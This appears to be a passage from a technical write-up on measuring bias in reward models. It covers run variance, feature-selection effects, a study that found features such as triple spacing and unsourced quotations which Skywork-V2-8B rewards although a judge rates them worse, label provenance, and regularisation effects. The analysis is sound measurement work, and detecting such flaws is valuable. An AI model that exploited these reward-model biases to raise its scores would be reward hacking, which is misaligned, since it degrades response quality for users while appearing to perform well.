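The differences between runs can be large. Liu, Ge and Zhu cite an earlier experiment with ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF. For three pairs whose average margin was close to zero, the margins had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.36 across the ten models, more than the whole list effect in the running example. Averaging over many pairs cancels some of this variation, but not the part that comes from one run learning to score lists higher than another does.

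*Directional Bias Amplification* trained each of three image classifiers five times and found that accuracy ranked the three consistently, while their intervals for bias amplification overlapped. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly with the same recipe and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling variation. *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on a language model with three seeds and measured effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The effects differed in sign, although each was statistically significant within its own run.

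Several runs are therefore necessary, and even five may not be enough. If the list effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the 95% interval for the average of five runs is about ±0.25.

### Features chosen because they stood out

Suppose an analyst tests 100 features that have no effect on a reward model, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The largest estimate will be about 0.25 on average. If the analyst then measures the label effect of only that feature, the estimate will probably be near zero, and the reward model will appear to amplify the feature. The usual remedy is to choose features on one set of prompts and measure them on another.

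Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, did this in a search for unknown faults in Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on RewardBench 2. They generated prompts on 20 topics and had a language model suggest features that were more common in high-scoring responses. GPT-5 mini added each feature to existing responses, and the researchers measured the average change in reward and how often Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judge, preferred the new version. They kept features that raised the reward but made responses worse according to the judge, asked for variations on them and repeated the process, testing about 320 features per topic.

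Wang and colleagues tested the surviving candidates on held-out prompts, with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each making the edits. They corrected the significance tests for the number of candidates, then removed near-duplicates and features that people might not mind, which left 17 candidates from 7 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows four of those 10, followed by one candidate that failed. Each cell gives the numbers for the three editors in the order above.

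| Added feature | Topic | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| Suggesting a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% |
| Quoting an official without a citation | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% |
| Describing mistakes that lead to getting caught | Unethical requests | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 23%, 57%, 21% |
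| Long bullets instead of short ones | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% |

Testing on new prompts removes luck in the choice of prompts but not in the choice of editor. The search used GPT-5 mini as its editor, so it could favour features that GPT-5 mini happened to add in ways that raised the reward. The long bullets are an extreme example, with an effect of 6.37 for GPT-5 mini and less than 1 for both Claude Haiku and Grok. Across all 17 candidates, the average effect was 2.03 with GPT-5 mini, 1.31 with Claude Haiku and 0.80 with Grok. GPT-5 mini may make stronger edits, but selection would produce the same pattern. An editor that was not used in the search gives a safer estimate.

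The choice of topics can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the effect ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails and averaged only about 0.07. The reward model favours triple spaces in some conversations, but not in general. Similarly, a list raised the reward by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides but by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts.

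Responses that already had the feature cause an error in the other direction. To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original response as the version without the feature. When the feature was long bullets, 29.7% of the originals already had it, and only 77.3% of the edited versions did. The two groups therefore differed by about 48 percentage points instead of 100, which could cut the measured effect roughly in half.

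One test checked whether the search would miss real biases by adding an artificial reward for three features (headers, lists and openings such as "Sure"), along with random noise. The language model could still suggest the right feature when the noise was much larger than the reward. It did best when some responses had the feature and others didn't. The test covered only the first step of the search, with ten attempts per setting, and did not check whether the later estimates are the right size.

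Plausible explanations often fail when tested. In the *RewardExplainer* experiments, He and colleagues trained explainers to suggest behaviours, and the best explainers' suggestions passed both the addition test and the removal test only 38% to 48% of the time.

### Why a judge can't replace the training labels

Wang and colleagues define a bias as a feature that the reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, scores highly and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates poorly. That definition suits a search for faults, but the judge did not write the labels that trained the reward model. If those labels favoured unsourced quotations as strongly as the reward model does, the quotations would still count as a bias even though the reward model had not amplified the preference for them.

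Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. People checked a small part of them with the help of search engines and language models. Groups of language models labelled many more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. In the large-scale stage, pairs kept their existing labels without another check if an earlier reward model was confident enough about them. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

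This process makes choosing a benchmark even harder. If the earlier reward model overvalued lists, it would send labels that went against lists for review more often than labels that favoured them. Some of its bias could then enter the final labels, and the new reward model could learn that bias without increasing it. An analyst would find amplification relative to the original labels but not the final ones.

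Anyone with access to the 26 million pairs could find those in which only one response has triple spaces and count how often that response was preferred. There may be very few such pairs, in which case the labels contain almost no evidence about triple spaces, and the preference probably comes from the base model or from how the reward model generalises.

### Regularisation and early stopping

Developers often use regularisation or stop training early to keep the model from fitting the training pairs closely. Both can shrink some effects more than others.

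For a simple weighted sum of uncorrelated features with small margins, a regularisation penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ per pair multiplies each weight $\theta$ by

$$\frac{s/4}{s/4 + \lambda}$$

where $s$ is the average squared difference in the feature. With $\lambda = 0.02$, a yes-or-no feature that differs in half of the pairs keeps 86% of its effect, while one that differs in 5% of pairs keeps only 38%. A penalty can therefore make a reward model look as if it ignores rare features, even when the labels favour them strongly.

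Early stopping tends to favour features that are easy to recognise, as in the image experiments by Hall and colleagues. Suppose a developer stops training the reward model in the running example when it has learned the full list effect of 0.14 but only half of the accuracy effect, 0.62. An analyst who looks only at lists will find that their effect matches the labels exactly. But the margins are too small overall, with a calibration slope of about 1.9. Rescaling them raises the list effect to 0.27, almost twice the label effect. If the developer later enlarges the rewards to compensate for the small margins, the excess will influence the chatbot.

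Using accuracy on held-out pairs to decide when to stop training won't reveal this, because the smaller accuracy effect still outweighs the list effect in every pair. An analyst can find it by measuring the list effect, the accuracy effect and the calibration slope at several points in training.
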